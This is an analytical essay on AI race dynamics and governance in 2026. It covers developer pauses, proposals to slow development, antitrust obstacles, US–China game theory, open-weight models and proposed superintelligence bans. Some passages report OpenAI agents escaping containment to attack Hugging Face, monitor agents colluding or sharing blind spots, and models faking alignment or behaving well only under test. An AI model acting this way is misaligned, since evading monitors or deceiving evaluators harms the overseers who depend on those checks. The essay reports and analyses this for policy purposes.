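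Self-interest may also explain the pauses. An AI company whose agents break into another business may face lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so stopping can benefit it even during a close race. The pauses were also short. OpenAI had released a newer Astra, 6.2, by late November, as TheZvi notes in *AI #196*. That OpenAI had to stop also suggests its earlier precautions were too weak. It had deliberately switched off the model's usual safeguards for the July test, according to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), and then failed to contain the agents. The race may have made OpenAI hasty, but a company without competitors could have made the same mistake. The pauses are good evidence that racing developers will sometimes slow down alone, but not that they will slow down enough.

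On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted this. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, which means getting an AI to act as its developers intend. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

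*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead. On paper, this is the clearest case of a developer agreeing to slow down significantly without waiting for its rivals to do so or for a disaster of its own.

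Nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original date, will know when training begins and decides when the safety work is good enough. The prospectus for its stock market listing disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the company probably did postpone something. But smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before it listed. Investors didn't seem worried. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the news spread, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

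Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, as the race model would predict when a competitor slows down. This shows why a developer that pauses alone may not be willing to do so for long. It doesn't prove that Google cut any precautions, since a company can release models often and still test them well.

### Restraint on condition that others join

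Developers' proposals for going further nearly all depend on other parties. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic committed itself to. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. In the third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, and that the real slowdown always depended on others.

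Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Altman supported Amodei. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The support from three direct competitors is easier to understand if they are in a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the term for rival states that would rather hold back together and race only because they expect the others to. Companies in that position would mainly need a way to check on one another. If each would prefer to race whatever the others did, they would also need someone to punish those who broke any agreement.

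The two proposals of 30 November differ on this point. Amodei now wants legislation, because voluntary measures don't reach companies that refuse to join. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and a public agency or licensed tester could block any that was too dangerous. Developers would also have to admit embedded evaluators, meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research.

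The waiting period limits how often one generation of AI can start work on the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 such starts a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. Training also takes time, so the shorter waits may rarely make a difference. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed periods "too fast" and says that nothing in the plan would stop a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams (2026). The effect on the leader's advantage depends on the rule's wording. If a rival must also wait when it reaches the same level, the leader keeps its lead. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, a rival that catches up could start on its next model at once and narrow the gap.

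OpenAI's proposal, which Altman and Greg Brockman published a few hours after Amodei's, is for developers to agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive. It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

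Shared figures could, in principle, solve part of the trust problem. But OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's numbers. If the figures mainly showed each company how close its rivals were, without binding anyone, they might only add to the competitive pressure. In the model, such openness helps most when enmity is low.

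It also matters whether the companies support their published proposals in Congress. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's plan but says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. He says the draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei says he will now make the new legislation one of his top priorities. Lobbying for a strong bill that binds Anthropic as well as its rivals would be better evidence of the company's intentions than another delay that outsiders cannot check.

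### The White House Accord

The only agreement that all the leading companies have signed commits them to very little. On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord, a voluntary 308-word statement that he called "morally binding". Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* says that the text contained no deadlines, penalties or named auditors, and that all the signatories already had the kind of controls it described.

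An accord that commits companies to what they already do leaves the race unchanged. It could still become useful if the auditors that the signatories have agreed to hire gave each company reliable evidence about the others. The reliability of that evidence depends heavily on who pays the auditors. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That averages $200 million a year, which gives Accenture an obvious reason not to upset Anthropic. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development, which competitors would most need to agree on.

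### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Even if every developer wanted to sign a stronger agreement, American law might forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint promise to slow AI development as a restriction on output. A joint programme of safety research in which each company still set its own timetable would carry much less legal risk.

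Developers who agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still violate antitrust law. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cites, the National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Developers who said that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

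Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will have to prove an agreement, because a company that pauses on its own does not violate the Sherman Act. The case could still discourage developers from announcing that they will slow down if others do, and most of their proposals take that form.

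AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, says regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also believes companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

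These lawyers are right about some kinds of cooperation. Federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, and developers could similarly share warnings about dangerous model behaviour. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this precedent does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Those agreements would do the most to end a race, so antitrust law may be part of the reason developers don't coordinate.

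The law has a good reason to restrict agreements to slow down, because companies that make them can also agree to charge more, improve their products less and keep newcomers out. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of wanting to "form a cartel". Il Foglio makes the subtler argument that Anthropic is accepting a burden so that the state will impose it on competitors. Townhall adds that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can. It prefers legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does.

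This criticism is stronger against some measures than others. Compulsory audits could well protect large companies from small ones. A waiting period before a frontier model is allowed to work on its successor slows the leaders most and doesn't slow a start-up that isn't near the frontier. A rule that benefits Anthropic can also improve safety, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't settle whether Congress should pass it.

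Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. It would also bind developers that refuse to cooperate. But it would give officials the power to decide who may train a model and when. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the people who would regulate it, according to Freedom Bunker. An agency that could stop every developer would itself concentrate power unless courts and legislators could overrule it.

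## Rival states, open models and whether power stays dispersed

When many developers build AGI, no single owner decides for everyone. But this lasts only until one developer gains a decisive strategic advantage. If there were a 5 per cent chance of that each year, the chance over ten years would be 40 per cent. If the yearly chance halved every year, because governments and companies got better at defending themselves, the total would stay below 10 per cent however many years passed. Power therefore stays dispersed only if the leading developer's rivals become harder to overpower as AI improves.

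### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own defence can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which may leave all of them less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition, because the same data centre can train a model to design medicines or to plan cyberattacks.

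American restrictions on chips, for example, protect the American lead for now but give China another reason to stop depending on American suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the US government tightened its limits on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent also says China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own.

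### When racing pays

Whether two states can avoid a race depends on whether each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side races only because it expects the other to.

A simple calculation shows when a state would want to race. Suppose it values victory at *V*, mutual restraint at *R* and a catastrophe at −*L*, and a race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If the state is certain to finish first, it expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* from racing. It prefers this to restraint only when

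(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* > *R*, which simplifies to *p* < (*V* − *R*)/(*V* + *L*).

With *V* = 100, *R* = 50 and *L* = 400, the limit is 10 per cent. If the two states also agreed to share the benefits of AI, and this raised *R* to 80, the limit would fall to 4 per cent.

Few states can be certain of winning. Suppose defeat is worth −100, because the rival then dominates, and the state has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A race that avoids catastrophe is then worth 80 on average instead of 100, and the highest risk of catastrophe at which racing is still worthwhile falls to about 6 per cent. With a 75 per cent chance of winning, the average is 50, which is no better than restraint even if the race carries no risk of catastrophe.

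The choice changes again if the rival might race anyway, because holding back no longer guarantees 50. The next table assumes that a state racing alone always wins, and that two racing states have equal chances:

| What the two states do | Payoff to the first state, *p* = 5% | Payoff to the first state, *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| Only the first state races | 75 | 0 |
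| Both race | −20 | −80 |
| Only the rival races | −115 | −160 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the first state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent it is a trust dilemma, and the state should hold back if it is at least 62 per cent confident that its rival will too. The confidence it needs falls from 90 per cent when the risk is 12 per cent to 20 per cent when the risk is 50 per cent.

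The two states may also disagree about the danger. If one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first will race even if inspectors assure it that the second is holding back. The second will then race as well, since −80 is better than −160. Evidence about the danger might solve this problem, but inspections can't.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should conclude that the race is too dangerous to run. Those reasons depend on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect their survival. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence,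 which today protects a weaker nuclear power from a stronger one.

The first danger is war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories beforehand. China might not attack the United States if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but data centres that large are hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Tighter security would not remove the danger either, because if China could no longer keep up by stealing the research, it would have more reason to attack.

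A sudden leap would also make the AI harder to control, since developers would have little time to check whether their safety methods still worked on a much more capable system. Losing control would be especially dangerous if that system could defeat the world's armies.

Even a successful American project could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend if the few people in charge turned it against Congress and the courts. Racing would make this more likely, because the government would have to work fast and in secret.

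Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma and that even imperfect verification could keep them out of a race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that its rival will. The earlier example, with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, required 62 per cent confidence. Imperfect verification could therefore be enough, but how reliable it must be depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

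The best reply is that a rival may race regardless, and Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will then build superintelligence, because building it carries the lower risk.

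This example leaves out war. If building superintelligence also carried a 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would rise to 23.5 per cent and restraint would be safer. The reply also assumes that the chance of a Chinese project is fixed, but China might start one in response to an American project, or drop its plans under a treaty it could verify. The reply would still be hard to rebut if American leaders were convinced that China would build superintelligence whatever they did.

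Much therefore depends on whether states can check on each other. Arms control is difficult because inspectors who see enough to confirm a state is complying may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because they think a project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can find, and would be separate from most civilian AI.

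The second part of this looks doubtful in late 2026. Anthropic's AI agents do research on an internal platform while the company sells similar models to the public, and a satellite cannot tell whether a chip is being used for research or for customers. An intelligence explosion might therefore look the same in satellite images as an increase in sales. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, which brings back the conflict between openness and security. Governments might still accept such inspections because the benefits of avoiding a race are very large.

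### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival states can restrain one another without trusting each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they predict that a state losing the race would sabotage the leader's project, for fear of the leader's dominance or of an AI that nobody controlled. The losing state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, then attack power supplies, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would gain much from a bid for dominance. The three call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

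This theory relies on the same threat of attack that Katzke and Futerman count among the dangers of a race. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that the nuclear analogy holds, because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a state would have to guess when a rival's AI project had become dangerous enough to attack. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that foreign governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm or mistake an ordinary training run for a decisive one.

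Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if its rival succeeded, and that sabotage would certainly stop the rival but lead to retaliation that caused a loss of 20. The state has reason to attack once it puts the chance of imminent success above 20 per cent. The rival then has a reason to make its project look less advanced than it is. Because the state knows this, it has less reason to believe reassuring evidence. A threat meant to discourage dangerous projects may therefore lead states to hide them and to attack harmless ones.

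Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage doesn't have to be certain to work, since even a modest chance of it makes a bid for dominance less attractive. But a project with copies of its model in several places could recover from most cyberattacks, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. A stable stand-off would preserve some balance between the states able to carry out sabotage. It would do much less for countries without that ability, and it would not protect citizens whose own government used AI against them.

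### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have agreed on little that would slow a race. After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

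Such a channel could be valuable even if neither side slowed down. If a software fault ruined a Chinese training run, Beijing might suspect American sabotage, and a quick exchange could prevent retaliation. On 10 November Bessent described plans for the two countries to discuss how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control. It was unclear from his prepared remarks whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

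Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the new understanding. In the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi called more generally for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

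The two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who had ten seconds to approve an AI's plan would arguably satisfy the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

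On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would require or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win. At the summit in Shenzhen, however, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

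None of this limits the training of more capable models, and Bessent says the military understanding has nothing to do with competition. Two states could require human approval for every missile launch and still race to superintelligence. The talks could help with a trust dilemma if each side kept promises the other could check, but so far they have produced no such promise about AI development.

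### What open-weight models disperse

Open-weight models spread access more directly than diplomacy does. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it cannot cut off users or raise the price, and a hospital in a poor country can run the model without asking an American company. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes China's government as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

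The size of the benefit depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. The real lag may be longer, because open-weight models may do better on public tests than on private ones, as the later revision of the Artificial Analysis index suggested. The estimate also leaves out models that companies keep for their own use.

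A short lag protects people only while progress is slow. As in the earlier example of two rivals, a three-month lag could grow to 30 months if AI research sped up only the leading closed developer. The leader could also stop selling its best model, and developers that train their own models on its answers would then lose a source of improvement when they most needed it.

Open weights give people a model but not the chips to run it. If a company and a university have the same model but the company has 10,000 times as many chips, the company can run 10,000 times as many AI researchers or hackers. Open weights let the university check what the model can do and use it for its own work, but they don't make the university as powerful as the company.

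Users of an open-weight model also have no say in what its developer trains next or whether it publishes the result. A company that releases models to win customers can stop once it has them, and a government can forbid further releases. Existing copies would remain, but they would fall further behind newer models each year. Open-weight models therefore protect people better against losing the AI they already have than against a company or state that gains much stronger AI.

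### Easier misuse

The same openness makes misuse harder to stop. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and ban the customers who send them, but users of an open-weight model can run it in private and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If someone discovers a serious danger after release, the developer cannot recall the copies.

The danger grows with the number of people who can cause serious harm. In a hypothetical example, if ten groups could do so and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of trying and succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 1 per cent. With 1,000 such groups, it would be about 63 per cent. This calculation leaves out defenders, who can also use open models to find software flaws and develop medicines. An attacker may also still need laboratory skills or materials that a model cannot supply.

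Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the danger. A company can repair a software flaw within hours of finding it, but a country cannot vaccinate its population that quickly. This favours publishing models that mainly help with programming over those that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

Misuse could also end the dispersal of power indirectly. After a devastating attack, voters might accept a single national project or strict state control over computing, because they would blame widespread access to AI. If open models made such an attack likely, they would only delay the concentration of power.

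### AI systems checking one another

Dispersal could also help if rival AI systems monitored one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a world in which AGI first appears as a network of specialised agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. For a financial report, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth assign the work and write the summary. Cost would favour such a network because customers can usually use a cheaper specialist instead of the best model.

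Nobody would own the whole of this AGI, but responsibility for it would also be unclear. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that it might have no obvious moment of arrival, so people might not recognise it immediately. It could also emerge suddenly if someone introduced a better system for assigning tasks to the agents. The owner of that system might have more power than the owner of any single model, as the owner of a dominant router would in a market of specialised models.

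The agents might also collude instead of checking one another. If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of sabotage attempts and their mistakes are independent, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spot, one attempt in ten may get past them all. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the same attack on Hugging Face, so using more agents from one developer may add little protection.

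Tomašev and colleagues propose running agents in controlled markets, separate from the open internet, where people would verify important actions before they affected the outside world. Monitors would look for groups of agents that had formed a stable centre of power. These measures could make collusion harder, but whoever controlled the gateways between the markets and the outside world would decide which agents could act. Checks among rival systems are better protection when different companies build the systems and several independent bodies run the monitors.

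### Losing influence without a winner

If all these checks worked, many companies and states would still hold AGI, but most people might have little power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if no developer won and no AI rebelled. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and create.

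Competition would gradually remove that need. A company that kept human managers would lose business to one whose AI made decisions faster and more cheaply. A state that refused to automate its economy or army would fall behind its rivals. Each decision to replace people might make sense to whoever made it, even if hardly anyone wanted the combined result.

Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of a country's income, and taxes on them pay for most of the government. If AI takes over most work and wages fall to 10 per cent, the government will depend on taxing AI companies. Ministers may then worry more about a large company moving abroad than about a general strike. The company can use this influence to obtain laws that make people even less necessary, while persuasive AI helps change what voters want. Some oil-rich states are a milder example, because governments funded by oil revenue need their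 citizens' taxes and consent less.

A sceptic can answer that if AI faithfully serves companies' human owners, power passes to shareholders rather than machines, and that governments already know how to tax profits and widen ownership. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument also applies to owners. An owner who often overrules a better-informed AI will lose money to one who doesn't, so shareholders could keep their legal rights while making fewer and fewer real decisions.

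Pensioners are a better counterexample. They don't work, but they vote, and governments pay and listen to them. Laws and habits can therefore preserve people's influence when their labour is no longer needed. But pensioners live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to grow old themselves. No society has tested whether the same protection would last if almost nobody worked.

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, raised a similar concern in an essay on 22 November. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to avoid one, according to VOA. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, one company's researchers could not do this alone, because a rival that left more decisions to AI would outperform their company. Voters in one country would have the same problem if rival countries kept automating.

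## Bans on development: how they would work and how they could fail

A ban that bound every developer would remove the pressure to automate, which comes from rivals who won't wait. No country has banned AGI or superintelligence, but legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans, and researchers have drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt. Any of these would need a precise definition of what is forbidden and a way to catch people who build it anyway, without giving the enforcer too much power.

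### Pauses, conditional halts and permanent bans

A temporary pause is easier to accept because it ends on a fixed date, but it ends then even if no one has made AI safer. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

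A conditional halt lasts until a stated condition is met, so it becomes permanent if that never happens. In October 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt on building data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended the halt, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

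A permanent ban has no built-in end, though a later legislature can repeal it. Its supporters have to argue that no foreseeable safety research would make the technology acceptable, which is a much stronger claim than that it is unsafe today.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a conditional halt on less capable systems. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The halt applies to "advanced" AI, which the House bill generally defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not already on the market, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

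This would stop nearly all work on new frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is half of what OpenAI used more than three years ago. People could keep using the models they already have. But taken literally, the rule against modification would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw.

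The length of the halt would depend on officials. A president who disliked the halt could staff the department quickly and have it issue weak rules, while one who wanted a longer halt could leave posts empty.

Once the rules were in place, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

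Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could spend up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other offenders could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose the assets and intellectual property involved in a violation or face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

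The sponsors say the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if they could not continue safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, claims that none of them has taken "meaningful steps" to keep these promises. That is harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some training in August, but OpenAI alone decided when that pause would end.

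The bill faced long odds in the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It remains in committee and will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The new Congress should be friendlier. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

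President Trump could veto a ban, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even if every Democratic senator voted for the ban, the sponsors would need 11 Republicans. They also can't count on every Democrat or every safety group. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told reporters that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

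A British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, has even less chance of passing. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

### Deciding what counts as superintelligence

The American sponsors' first definition included AI that only matches human performance. They dropped it in less than three weeks, and by 23 September the ban covered only AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

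Neither version makes clear which humans or fields count. Suppose an AI beats the best specialists in 60 of 100 fields but can't run a small shop. It is superintelligent if every field counts equally, but perhaps not if fields are weighted by how many people work in them. A developer could also divide the work among specialised models, none of which outperforms people in most fields, as in the network of agents that Google DeepMind's researchers describe.

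The bill also forbids systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This provision covers systems much closer to existing technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 report on avoiding extinction, current models have pretended in tests to share their developers' goals. If that counts as deceiving people, the ban might cover models like those already on sale.

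Legislatures often pass laws with broad terms and let an agency or the courts fill in the details. That is riskier for this bill because it carries prison sentences, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't clearly define what it forbids. A compute threshold avoids most of this problem because engineers can calculate before a training run how many operations it will need, and an inspector can check the calculation.

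### How a compute threshold wears out

A compute threshold is clear but becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. A developer who stays just below a limit of 10²⁵ operations could then build a system that would take about 27 times that limit today.

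The next table shows how this affects enforcement if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, achieves in training.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Time needed with 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 12 days |

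The House bill allows for this by letting the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year. To keep up with a threefold annual improvement, the secretary would have to cut the threshold by two thirds each year. Each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the law, and they would lobby against the cuts. A secretary could also raise the threshold and end most of the ban without a vote in Congress.

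An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, protects against that but makes the definition slower to change. It sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the Energy Department could change the definition only by a rule that Congress approves, according to Congress Docket. If Congress approved no change for three years, a run just under the threshold would then match one of 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations today.

Algorithms might improve more slowly under a ban, since developers find many improvements through large experiments that the ban would forbid. But a threshold on training computation would not cover gains from other sources, such as giving a finished model more time to reason. To keep dangerous AI out of reach for decades, a government would probably have to restrict research as well as computation.

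### The case for a worldwide halt

MIRI argues that developers are close to building AI that outperforms the best human experts at any task, but don't understand how their systems work and cannot reliably control what those systems try to do. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. MIRI therefore expects that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue its own goals and probably cause human extinction.

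If this is right, it hardly matters who builds superintelligence. In MIRI's scenario of a US national project, the government races for a decisive strategic advantage, and rivals may sabotage the project or go to war to stop it. Even if the United States won, MIRI expects the AI would eventually end up with the power.

A light-touch approach leaves most decisions to companies, as the United States did in April 2026. MIRI thinks this might carry a slightly lower risk of war and lasting authoritarian rule, because the race would be quieter and development less centralised. But powerful open-weight models would make misuse easier, and MIRI argues that biological weapons are easier to make with AI's help than to defend against.

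Threats of sabotage might keep AI capabilities low, but some projects could go undetected, and the threats could lead to war. MIRI points out that states might also build very capable AI for economic reasons, even after giving up on military dominance.

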